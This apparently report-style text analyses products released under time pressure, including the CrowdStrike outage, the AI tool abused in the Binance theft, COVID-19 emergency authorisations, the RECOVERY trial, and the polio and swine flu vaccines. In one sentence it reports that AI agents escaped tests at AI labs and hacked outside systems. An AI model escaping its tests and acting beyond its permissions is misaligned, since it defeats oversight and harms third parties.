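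## Investigations of security tools that failed after release

One of the most detailed public investigations of a failed security tool, into the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, predates the rush of 2026. The outage is strong evidence that missing tests cause harm, but much weaker evidence that the tests were missing because of haste.

A fault can remain in a released tool because someone skipped a planned test to save time, because no one planned the right test, or because a test ran but missed the fault. Only the first is a clear sign that pressure reduced testing.

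### Two speeds of release

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors customers' computers for attacks. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor nearly everything but an error can crash the machine.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It tested new program code, which included the sensor's AI models, with automated and manual tests, then released it to its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released detection content, a set of rules describing suspicious behaviour, faster and without a staged rollout, and customers had no comparable way to delay it.

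In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike says it designed this content to respond to changing threats "at operational speed". Customers who had to wait for a new version of the program would be exposed to new attack techniques in the meantime. The threat had therefore shaped the release process well before July 2024.

But CrowdStrike also regarded the content as configuration data rather than code, and had designed the sensor to handle faulty content without crashing. A company that thinks a file cannot crash a computer has less reason to test the file thoroughly, even without time pressure. CrowdStrike does not say how much each consideration contributed to the lighter checks.

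CrowdStrike released its AI models more slowly and in stages, and it describes the content that failed as separate from them. The outage is therefore evidence about how vendors release urgent protection, not about how reliable defensive AI is.

### The missing input

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of its sensor that could detect attacks on the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The definition of the rules for detecting these attacks listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed for almost five months because every such rule released before July had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor did not have to read that input.

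On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st position of a list. The list had only 20 values, so when Windows next notified the sensor of a message between programs, the sensor read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed the computer.

| Check | Did CrowdStrike run it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases during development | Yes | Missed the fault, because every case had a wildcard in the 21st position |
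| Stress test on 5 March | Yes | Missed the fault, because the test rule accepted any value |
| Automatic validator on 19 July | Yes | Missed the fault, because it checked the rules against the definition (21 inputs) rather than the code (20) |
| Trying each new rule on a test machine | No | Would have crashed the test machine |
| Staged rollout of detection content | No | Would have confined the crashes to the first group |

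CrowdStrike had released four rules of this kind in March and April, and all of them had worked, which gave it further grounds for confidence. But none of them used the 21st input, so their success was no evidence that this input worked. Microsoft's certification programme could not have tested the faulty rule, because it tests each sensor version with the content available at the time, and CrowdStrike wrote the rule later.

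Waiting would not have protected customers. Following Beattie and colleagues' proposal, a cautious company might have let others use the new sensor for a month before installing it. The company would still have crashed with everyone else in July, because a month of use could not reveal a fault that no rule had yet triggered.

The missing tests would have taken little effort. As The Stack points out, CrowdStrike relied on its validator instead of testing updates on real machines. A single test machine would probably have crashed within minutes. It would have been even easier to compare the number of inputs in the definition with the number in the code, a check CrowdStrike's engineers wrote on the day of the outage.

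CrowdStrike had never required either test for each new rule, and it does not report dropping them because of a deadline. It released the July rules "as part of regular operations" to collect data on possible new attack techniques. This counts against the idea that a sudden threat made the company test less. However, CrowdStrike wrote the analysis itself while customers were threatening to sue, so it had little reason to disclose it if anyone had hurried.

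### The losses

CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. By then the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. The outage disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare. Many machines crashed again each time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online after ten days.

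The best-known loss estimate, from Parametrix, is $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. The estimate comes from a model rather than from companies' accounts, and Parametrix sells insurance against cloud outages. It also leaves out smaller firms, most foreign companies, and the passengers and patients who lost time or treatment, so the worldwide loss was probably larger. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million, though CrowdStrike disputed how much of that was its fault.

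### What a staged rollout would have cost

Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the July rules to its own computers and 1% of its customers' machines, then waited two hours before sending them to the rest. CrowdStrike took only 78 minutes to notice the real crashes and withdraw the update, so two hours would probably have been enough. About 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If losses had fallen in proportion, they would have been $54 million rather than $5.4 billion.

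The other machines would have received the rules two hours late, but for this update the delay would have done almost no harm, because the rules were meant to collect data.

This comparison overstates the benefit of staging, though, because a vendor does not know in advance which update is faulty and has to delay all of them, including those that would stop an attack. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one update in 10,000 would cause an outage like CrowdStrike's, and that a serious break-in costs a customer $5 million. Staging then saves an average of about $535,000 per update, so it is worthwhile if the delay lets through fewer than one extra break-in for every nine updates. If only one update in 100,000 would cause such an outage, the limit would be one extra break-in for every 93 updates.

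A two-hour hold could plausibly meet the first condition. A full day is harder to justify, because it gives attackers 12 times as long and would have been no better at catching this fault. It would catch some slower faults, such as a rule that blocks a program the finance department runs only in the evening. When an attack is already spreading, a vendor could cut the hold to a few minutes on its own machines, which would probably still have exposed the July fault. In the earlier cost formula, faults that crash computers at once have a very high testing speed, so the best testing time is short but rarely zero.

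### An older failure at McAfee

Security vendors were making similar mistakes long before attackers used AI. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that wrongly flagged a core Windows file as a virus. Computers running a common version of Windows XP lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly.

According to a McAfee document reported on by Ed Bott of ZDNet, the company had not tested the current version of its scanner on that version of Windows, and staff had skipped a standard peer review of the new virus description. Because the review was a planned check, this case fits the claim that haste reduces testing better than CrowdStrike's does. But staff may have skipped it either because they were rushing to counter a new virus or because they had grown careless after years of routine updates.

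### Errors by defensive AI

In spring 2025 Microsoft told users of Exchange Online, its email service, that a machine-learning model was marking legitimate messages from Gmail accounts as spam because they resembled spam. These false positives were widespread but fairly mild, since people can recover messages from a junk folder.

Security tools do more damage when they lock people out. On 20 April 2025 many organisations found that Microsoft's login service had locked some of their users' accounts because their passwords had supposedly leaked. Microsoft said it had stored some login tokens by mistake and had set off false alerts when it cancelled them. It did not blame an AI model, but an AI agent with permission to lock accounts could easily have acted on the same alerts. Testing the agent on past incidents might not reveal this risk, because the error was in the data it received. A cap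 on how many accounts it could lock in an hour would have limited the damage whatever the cause.

Faulty repairs written by AI are harder to trace. A bad repair looks like any other bug in a program's history, and a company that finds one can undo it without telling anybody. A company can also keep it private when an agent shuts down the company's own server. The agents that escaped from tests at Anthropic and OpenAI hacked other people's systems, which would have been much harder to conceal.

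The SANS survey showed that small errors are common. Few of them are likely to have led to a public investigation, so a short list of published failures is weak evidence that defensive AI is safe.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Nine days earlier, they had used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help take control of two engineers' computers, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

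Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that this was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he said "none of it required a model" about the other steps, and called the theft the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI. Cybore sells protection against another part of the attack, so Segal has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the AI tool's role.

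Press accounts of Binance's findings describe the tool only as internal. They do not say how Binance had tested it or whether it was related to security, so the theft may not have involved defensive AI. A hijacked security tool would, however, pose the same danger.

Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, said on 28 November that the exchange had loosened some employees' access during this year's AI push, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), a second-hand account in Ukrainian, reports that Yi He described a possible link between the theft and overly broad access granted while Binance introduced its AI tools. EconoTimes does not report this link. InternetUA adds that the final technical cause is still unknown.

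If He's suspicion is right, Binance is the most expensive known example of a firm that adopted AI before restricting what the AI could access. In that case, the missing safeguard was a review of the AI's permissions, a step that only 43% of the organisations with AI agents in Syskit's study had completed. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have replaced this review, because a thief can also use a tool that answers every question correctly.

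Even then, it would be unclear whether attackers caused the haste. Binance was under constant attack and reported stopping 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026, but companies also adopt AI to save money or keep up with competitors. The whole loss can't be attributed to the AI tool either, because the hackers already controlled one employee's computer and might have reached the other two without the tool. The exchange and others also froze about $2.85 billion in assets.

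After the theft, Binance announced more spending on AI that detects attacks, a clear case of an attack pushing a defender to adopt AI. It also promised to restrict employees' access, set up isolated environments that raise an alert when they detect danger, and let three outside security companies audit it. Binance has therefore promised more careful checks along with more AI, but it has not published how it will test the new detection tools.

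### Attacks that nobody counts

The evidence from incidents is biased against fast releases. CrowdStrike had to explain the update that crashed 8.5 million computers, and it published its root-cause analysis within three weeks. But when an update stops a break-in, often nobody learns how far the attacker would have got. CrowdStrike writes that regular updates let its products adapt quickly to new threats, which is surely true of some updates, but in investigating the crash it had no reason to estimate how many attacks earlier fast updates had stopped. A reader who knew only about the outage would conclude that vendors should wait longer, even if fast updates had prevented greater losses over the years.

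The available figures for prevented losses mostly come from companies that benefit from reporting large numbers. Before the theft, Binance said its defences had "prevented $10.53B in user losses" from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, according to crypto.news. That is more than the hackers took in October. But the same sum is also described as "risky funds" that Binance blocked, and blocking a transfer doesn't always prevent a loss, since some of the transfers may have been harmless and some customers may have spotted the fraud themselves.

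The sources also give different periods for the same figure. According to crypto.news, Binance stopped 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in the first quarter of 2026. The OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, gives that number for the period since early 2025, which would make the quarterly rate about five times lower.

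Bias can also occur in the opposite direction. If inadequate testing causes a tool to miss an attack, the victim will probably blame the hackers, and the case will count as a reason to buy more protection.

Vendors could measure the value of speed with the staged rollouts they need anyway. A vendor could choose at random which machines receive an update first, then compare break-ins among those machines with break-ins among the ones still waiting. The difference would show how many additional break-ins a few hours of delay allows. A single update would provide little evidence, because attackers reach few machines in two hours, but a vendor that releases thousands of updates could combine the results.

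## Emergency approval of drugs, tests and vaccines

Medicine has better records than computer security of what happens when people release protective products early. Regulators publish their reasons for allowing a product, and researchers can later count deaths among patients who received it and those who didn't. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed some products on almost no evidence and others only after very large trials, so researchers can compare the results.

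### What an emergency use authorization requires

To get full approval, a drug's maker has to provide substantial evidence that the drug works, normally from well-controlled trials. An emergency use authorization requires evidence only that the product "may be effective", which FDA describes as a lower level of evidence, as Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) point out. The US introduced these authorizations in 2004, according to *Expediting approval for medical countermeasures to address high burden disease*.

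FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains the procedure. The secretary of health, defence or homeland security first has to determine that an emergency or a serious threat exists. The health secretary then declares that it justifies emergency use. After that, FDA can authorise a product if four conditions hold:

- The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
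- It is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved alternative is available.

One official therefore declares the emergency and another judges the product. In a company, the security chief often does both, and may judge a tool more leniently after announcing that the company urgently needs one.

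When FDA authorises a product for emergency use, it has to make sure, as far as the emergency allows, that doctors and patients know which risks and benefits are still unknown, and that patients know they can refuse. Makers of unapproved products have to keep records, and side effects have to be monitored and reported. But patients get a fact sheet instead of the written consent form used in a trial, and no ethics board reviews the treatment, according to *Role of CTSA institutes and academic medical centers in facilitating preapproval access*.

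FDA can revoke an authorisation if new evidence shows that the product does not work, if side effects turn up, or if a factory inspection goes badly. The authorisation also lapses when the health secretary's declaration ends, which can take years. The first Covid-19 declaration, for diagnostic tests, took effect on 4 February 2020, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization*. Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) reports that the declarations for devices, including tests, will end on 26 December 2026, nearly seven years after that first declaration, and the one for drugs and biological products on 29 June 2027.

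The law sets no minimum number of patients or trials. FDA decides case by case how much evidence makes it reasonable to believe that a product may work, and the amount it required varied greatly in 2020.

### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for certain patients in hospital with Covid-19. FDA (2020) later listed the evidence it had used. The drugs had acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement compared with an unspecified control group. A French survey of 20 patients found that the virus declined faster in people who took hydroxychloroquine than in a comparison group, but the study was not randomised. Doctors knew the drugs' side effects from years of use, and many were already prescribing them for Covid-19.

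FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. By then RECOVERY, a large British trial, had found no benefit. In its final results, 27.0% of patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of those given usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. FDA also cited reports of serious heart problems.

One of FDA's reasons did not depend on data from new patients. Its pharmacologists reread the studies it had relied on in March and found a faulty comparison, which FDA could have caught then by reading them more carefully. The studies had compared the drug's concentration in the fluid around infected cells with its much higher concentration in lung tissue, where the drug accumulates inside cells. They should have used the concentration of free drug outside the cells instead. At the authorised doses, that concentration was far too low to stop the virus,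 and a dose high enough to stop it would have been toxic.

Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020) reports that Rick Bright, who had run the agency that requested the authorisation, objected that some imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that FDA had not inspected. FDA replied that it had sampled and tested the drugs. This was different testing rather than less testing, although tests on samples may miss problems that an inspector would see.

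It is hard to tell how much harm the authorisation itself did. US doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, as FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* notes, so many patients would have received hydroxychloroquine without it. The authorisation probably made the drug seem more credible, but nobody knows how many extra prescriptions that caused.

### Antibody tests

An antibody test shows whether someone has had an infection. On 16 March 2020 FDA let companies sell such tests for Covid-19 without authorisation, as long as they had checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. Within two weeks 37 manufacturers had told FDA they planned to sell one, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*.

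Many of the tests did not work well. Two FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, admitted this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2021 and called the policy "flawed". CNN reported that they had wanted to let researchers find out quickly how far the virus had spread. But other government officials had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy, which helped create a rush of poor products.

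FDA reversed the policy on 4 May, after seven weeks. It gave manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorisation with data on how well their tests worked, and it recommended minimum levels of accuracy, according to CDC's *FDA Updates Policy about Serology Tests for COVID-19* (2020). CNBC's *FDA tightens rules on coronavirus antibody tests after accuracy concerns* (2020) reported that FDA had by then authorised 12 antibody tests and was reviewing more than 250. FDA later dropped 225 tests, sent warning letters to 15 companies and put 88 foreign companies on an import inspection list. Quartz's *The FDA regrets flooding the market with Covid-19 antibody tests* describes the 225 as authorised, but most had probably been on sale without authorisation.

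Accuracy was especially important because few people had yet had the virus. The FDA recommended that a test detect at least 90% of past infections and wrongly flag at most 5% of people never infected. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had Covid-19. A test that just meets both thresholds would detect 45 of them and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of its positive results would be wrong. Someone who trusts a false positive may stop taking precautions despite having no immunity. When real attacks are rare, most of a security tool's alerts can likewise be false.

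FDA's experience with swab tests for current infection suggests what a review of the antibody tests might have caught. Shuren and Stenzel reported that 82 of 125 applications from laboratories had problems with the test's design or with how the laboratory had checked it. FDA helped many developers fix the problems before it authorised their tests, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021). These were professional laboratories that presumably believed their tests were ready, so a vendor's assurance that it has validated a security tool deserves similar caution.

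### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and it contains their antibodies. It appeals to doctors in a new epidemic because they can collect it within weeks, long before anyone develops a drug. The FDA authorised it for Covid-19 on 23 August 2020. According to *Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration*, the FDA relied on experience from earlier epidemics, preclinical studies, small trials, observational studies and data from a national access programme that the Mayo Clinic sponsored.

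More than 70,000 Americans had received plasma through that programme by the time of the authorisation. Because the programme's main purpose was to give patients access, it had no untreated comparison group, so doctors could not tell how many of the treated patients would have died without plasma.

*Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) reports a British trial that randomly assigned 11,558 patients to plasma or usual care between May 2020 and January 2021. In each group, 24% died within 28 days. The American programme had treated about six times as many people as the British trial enrolled in both groups, but had not established whether plasma worked.

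Smaller trials had produced misleadingly promising results. In ten of them, with 1,495 patients in total, the death rate was 23% lower with plasma, although this could have been due to chance. When Abani and colleagues added their own results, the reduction shrank to 2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Plasma did little direct harm to the patients in RECOVERY. Doctors reported 16 severe allergic reactions among the 5,795 patients assigned to plasma and two among the 5,763 others. The larger drawback of its early use was that blood services and hospitals put effort into a treatment that did not help these patients. RECOVERY did not test whether plasma helps people who receive it before they are ill enough for hospital.

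### How RECOVERY combined speed with rigour

The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days before FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine. Results announced on 16 June showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Getting a reliable answer took 89 days, only ten days longer than hydroxychloroquine's authorisation lasted.

The organisers managed this by asking very little of busy hospital staff. A doctor at one of 176 British hospital organisations obtained the patient's consent and filled in a short form on a website, which assigned a treatment at random (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021). The doctor prescribed it from the hospital's ordinary supplies. Staff filled in one more form when the patient left hospital or died, or after 28 days, and the organisers took further information from existing health records. There was no placebo, so everyone knew who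 was getting which drug. That matters much less in a trial whose main outcome is death than in one that mainly measures how patients feel, where it would be a serious weakness.

Several treatments shared one comparison group, and the organisers could drop a treatment or add another without starting a new trial. They announced the hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone results only 11 days apart, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*.

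The trial also needed a lot of patients. Its steering committee calculated that if a fifth of patients died, 2,000 people on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care would give at least a 90% chance of detecting a reduction of one fifth in the death rate. The epidemic supplied those patients in under three months. The results differed sharply according to how ill patients were:

| Breathing support at the start | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care |
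|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

The drug prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have been worse off, although that difference could be due to chance. Without the trial, doctors would have struggled to discover this pattern. Many guidelines advised against steroids, while in some hospitals half of the patients received them. Following the guidelines would have led to more deaths, and giving the drug to everyone might have harmed the patients who were least ill. *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* reports that larger doses harmed patients who were short of oxygen but not yet receiving ventilatory support.

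Six other randomised trials found no difference in deaths with steroids, and the combined evidence depended heavily on RECOVERY, according to *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*. Some of those trials stopped recruiting once RECOVERY reported its result. A country that runs many small trials may therefore learn less than if it put the same patients into a single large trial.

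Testing still left some patients without a drug that worked. If everyone in the usual-care group had received dexamethasone, about 190 fewer would have died, based on the age-adjusted result. But nobody knew that in March 2020, and patients who received usual care instead of hydroxychloroquine were no worse off. NHS England estimated in March 2021 that dexamethasone had by then saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide.

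Enrolling more patients in the dexamethasone trial would have shortened the wait. Only about 15% of Britain's hospital patients with Covid-19 took part. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* uses the trial to argue that spending on faster recruitment can pay off. In the earlier cost formula, faster recruitment raises the speed of testing (k) instead of cutting its length.

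RECOVERY had advantages that many emergencies lack. The drugs already existed, and doctors knew their side effects. Britain had a single health service with shared records. Most patients who died did so within weeks, so the organisers didn't have to wait years to see whether a treatment worked.

### Vaccines

The FDA demanded far more evidence for Covid-19 vaccines. In June 2020 it said a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. In October it added that manufacturers should follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after the last dose, because serious side effects of vaccines usually begin within six weeks.

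Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had about 43,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. Eight people in the vaccine group developed Covid-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. Moderna's vaccine prevented about 94% in a trial with 30,000 participants. The FDA authorised the two vaccines on 11 and 18 December 2020. *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths* explains that millions of Americans received vaccines that the FDA had "authorized" but not yet "approved". The FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021, after longer follow-up.

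The two-month rule caused little delay. Pfizer announced its first result on 9 November and applied on 20 November, once it had enough safety data, so the rule added at most 11 days after that result. FDA then spent three weeks reviewing the application.

Even trials of this size could not reveal very rare side effects. In April 2021 US officials paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six reports of an unusual kind of blood clot among recipients of about 6.8 million doses. They found the problem within seven weeks of authorisation because doctors were reporting side effects. Early release also made later testing harder. Once the vaccines were available, Pfizer and Moderna offered them to trial participants who had received a placebo, because withholding them seemed wrong, so the trials lost the comparison group that would have shown how long protection lasted.

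| Product | Evidence before wide use | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody tests | Manufacturers' own checks | Many were inaccurate |
| Hydroxychloroquine | Laboratory studies and two small reports on patients | No benefit for hospital patients |
| Convalescent plasma | Small trials and studies without random assignment | No benefit for hospital patients in general |
| Vaccines | Randomised trials with tens of thousands of people | Large benefit, with rare side effects |

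Of these four products, those with the least evidence did worst. But four are too few to establish a rule, and these are famous partly because their results were so clear. Remdesivir, tocilizumab, baricitinib and Paxlovid also began under emergency authorisations and now have full approval for at least some patients, according to FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*.

FDA also had a good reason to set a higher standard for vaccines than for drugs given to hospital patients. Vaccines go to hundreds of millions of healthy people, while hospital patients are already in danger and doctors can watch them closely. The NCSC's criteria for automation follow similar reasoning.

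### Polio in 1955 and swine flu in 1976

Two earlier vaccination programmes show different ways haste can go wrong. On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a trial involving 1.8 million children. The US government licensed it within hours. Two weeks later, children who had received vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, began to fall ill. Some of Cutter's batches contained live virus, which caused about 40,000 mild cases of polio, paralysed some 200 people and killed ten.

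The trial was sound, but several laboratories had checked every batch of the vaccine it used. After licensing, the government relied mainly on the manufacturers' own tests and did not require them to report failed batches. Cutter had repeatedly found live virus in its batches, which would have shown an outside reviewer that its process was unreliable. A government scientist, Bernice Eddy, had also found live virus in samples of Cutter's vaccine before the release, but her superiors did not act on her warning. This is one of the clearest cases in history of missing checks causing harm. The checks would probably have taken weeks rather than years, although polio peaked in summer, so even a short delay in April would have done some harm.

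A defensive AI tool can fail in the same way if the vendor replaces the underlying model after the buyer's trial.

The swine flu programme went wrong for another reason: the vaccine had a rare side effect, and the pandemic it was meant to prevent never came. In February 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began in October. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all.

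More testing would hardly have helped. The manufacturers had tried the vaccine on several thousand people, but a trial would have needed about 300,000 vaccinated participants for a 95% chance of seeing even one extra case at that rate. Officials made the mistake of committing in March to vaccinate everyone and not reconsidering when the virus failed to spread over the summer. They could have made the vaccine and stored it until a second outbreak appeared. In the cost formula, they had greatly overestimated the daily loss from waiting (a). A company that buys an AI tool because it fears a wave of attacks could likewise install it, test it and keep its most drastic powers switched off until the attacks arrive. This works only if the company can switch those powers on faster than the attack spreads.

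### The cost of waiting

People have also died because regulators were cautious. In February 2020 the only Covid-19 test authorised in the US was from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and it had a fault that FDA's review had failed to catch. Other laboratories were ready to offer their own tests, but they needed FDA's permission first. The country therefore had no alternative for several weeks, a delay criticised in FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* (2020), a law firm's account.

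The lax policy on antibody tests came only weeks later, and may have been partly an overreaction to this failure. In *Improving the FDA*, Rinehart compares the slow approval of rapid Covid-19 tests in the US with Germany's record, and wants the law on emergency authorisations to take the harm caused by delay into account. The present law does not mention this harm, though FDA can consider it when assessing a product's benefits.

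Economists have tried to estimate how many people die because of delays in approval. Dale Gieringer estimated in the *Cato Journal* in 1985 that slow US drug approval led to the loss of 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 casualties prevented by the FDA's extra strictness. The first range is wide enough to show that the estimate is very uncertain, and the Cato Institute, which publishes the journal, campaigns against regulation.

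Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied the effects of the fees that drug companies paid from 1992, which let FDA hire more reviewers and decide sooner. They estimated that earlier access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that FDA approved in this period and later withdrew caused the loss of at most 56,000. This strongly supports faster decisions, but the companies still had to run their trials. The gain came mostly from reducing how long completed evidence waited for review. Similarly, if a firm's new security tool has passed its trial but is waiting a month for a committee to meet, the firm could deploy it sooner at no risk.

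Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that Covid-19 vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in its first year, an average of about 280,000 a week. Delaying the whole programme by a week could have led to roughly that many more deaths, though approving the vaccines a week earlier would have saved far fewer lives, because factories limited the supply for most of that year. The estimate still shows why a long trial is hard to defend once a product is very likely to work, and why it was valuable for manufacturers to build up stocks during the trials.

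FDA can also prepare before an emergency. It says it can issue an authorisation within hours or days if it has already reviewed most of the data. A company could similarly try out a defensive tool in a quiet month, before it needs to decide whether to let the tool act.

### AI in hospitals during the pandemic

Hospitals also adopted AI under pressure. The Epic Deterioration Index is a score that predicts which hospital patients are about to get worse, based on data such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. Epic, which sells records software to many US hospitals, developed the score using data from patients treated before the pandemic. In April 2020 the news site STAT reported that dozens of hospitals were using it on Covid-19 patients while many of the hospitals were still struggling to find out whether it worked for those patients.

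The concern was reasonable because Covid-19 patients could seem fairly well and then decline within hours, so patterns from other illnesses might not have applied. Karandeep Singh and colleagues checked the score on 392 Covid-19 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In 103 of these, the patient went into intensive care, needed a ventilator or died. At a high threshold, the score flagged 14% of the patients, and 74% of those deteriorated. But it flagged only 39% of all who deteriorated. A hospital could sensibly use such a score to decide whom to check first, but it would have been dangerous to assume that everyone below the threshold was safe.

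Singh's team posted its first results online that spring, so the check took weeks rather than years. Each hospital already had the scores and outcomes in its records, and comparing them put no patient at risk. As with the tests missing at CrowdStrike, the easiest check would have revealed a lot.

The pandemic also disrupted AI tools that hospitals had been using for years. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, raised many more alerts in spring 2020 because Covid-19 causes similar symptoms, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off. Even a security tool that passed every test can go wrong in the same way when attackers change their methods or a whole workforce suddenly starts working from home.

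Researchers were meanwhile building new models quickly. Laure Wynants and colleagues reviewed them in the *BMJ*, starting with 31 models in April 2020 and updating the review as more appeared. The last update covers 606 prognostic models, which predict who will catch Covid-19 or how ill they will become. That count includes new tests of existing models. The reviewers judged 545 (90%) to be at high risk of bias and 29 to be at low risk. The most common faults were too few patients and poor measurement of how well the model worked.

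The low-bias studies also show that models tend to perform worse on new patients. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models scored between 0.77 and 0.93 in development studies, and between 0.56 and 0.78 in studies that tried models on other patients. Defensive AI tools will probably show a similar drop when they move from the vendor's data to a buyer's network.

A high risk of bias does not prove that a model is wrong, and most of these models were probably never used in hospitals, so the review is better evidence of hurried research than of harm to patients. It also doesn't show that the pandemic lowered standards, because earlier reviews had found similar faults in medical prediction models before the pandemic. Likewise, if security firms never ran trials even before attackers had AI, their lack of trials now doesn't show that AI-enabled attackers lowered standards.

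### What carries over to defensive AI

RECOVERY's method is the easiest to adopt. A company that switches on an AI tool during an emergency could assign it a random half of the alerts and handle the rest with the old process. If the tool handles every alert, the company will gain a lot of experience but have nothing to compare it with, as happened in the Mayo Clinic's plasma programme. The company should start the comparison on the first day, because managers may later be as unwilling to withhold a popular tool as the vaccine makers were to withhold their vaccines.

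Results are harder to measure in security than in medicine. RECOVERY had survival data for nearly every patient, whereas a company may never learn of an attack that both processes missed. But a security team can stage its own attacks, while doctors can rarely infect volunteers on purpose, so in this respect a careful company can test faster than a hospital.

Test results go out of date sooner in security than in medicine because attackers adapt to a defence. Viruses change too, but they do not search a treatment for weak points. Dexamethasone works on the body's own inflammation, so its benefit should survive most changes in the virus. An attacker who can buy a copy of a security tool can try different tricks on it until one works. The results of a three-month trial could be out of date by the time it ended, which favours short tests that the company repeats, including some in which people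 try to fool the tool.

A company can withdraw software quickly, which can justify an earlier release for a tool whose mistakes are small and build up slowly, such as one that sorts emails. Quick withdrawal helps little if a tool can do all its damage at once, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

The largest difference is that no regulator licenses most security tools. This avoids a repeat of February 2020, when one agency's rules kept working tests out of use. But buyers of security tools, much like buyers of antibody tests before 4 May, must choose among many products using the makers' own accuracy figures, with no common threshold. FDA could order test makers to hand over their data and could remove tests that failed. A company that finds a serious fault in a security tool can stop using it but usually has no duty to tell anyone, so other buyers may have to discover the fault themselves.

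## Urgent purchases of protective equipment in past wars

Armed forces often decide for themselves whether the equipment they buy is ready, as companies do when they buy a security tool, whereas in medicine a separate regulator decides. In wartime, armed forces have to decide quickly. Auditors later examined several of these purchases in detail, and in two cases officials told them they had cut tests because of the threat. Nobody has published comparable evidence from computer security.

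### How an urgent purchase works

In peacetime, the US Department of Defense buys a system in three steps. It chooses the technology, tests whether the system works and survives in realistic use, and makes sure that factories can build it and units can maintain it. The department mostly finishes each step before starting the next, according to *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

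An urgent purchase starts when a commander in the field reports a need that existing equipment does not meet. Officials then write a short list of minimum requirements, look for something that manufacturers already sell, and order it while tests are still under way. They fix the remaining problems after troops start using the equipment.

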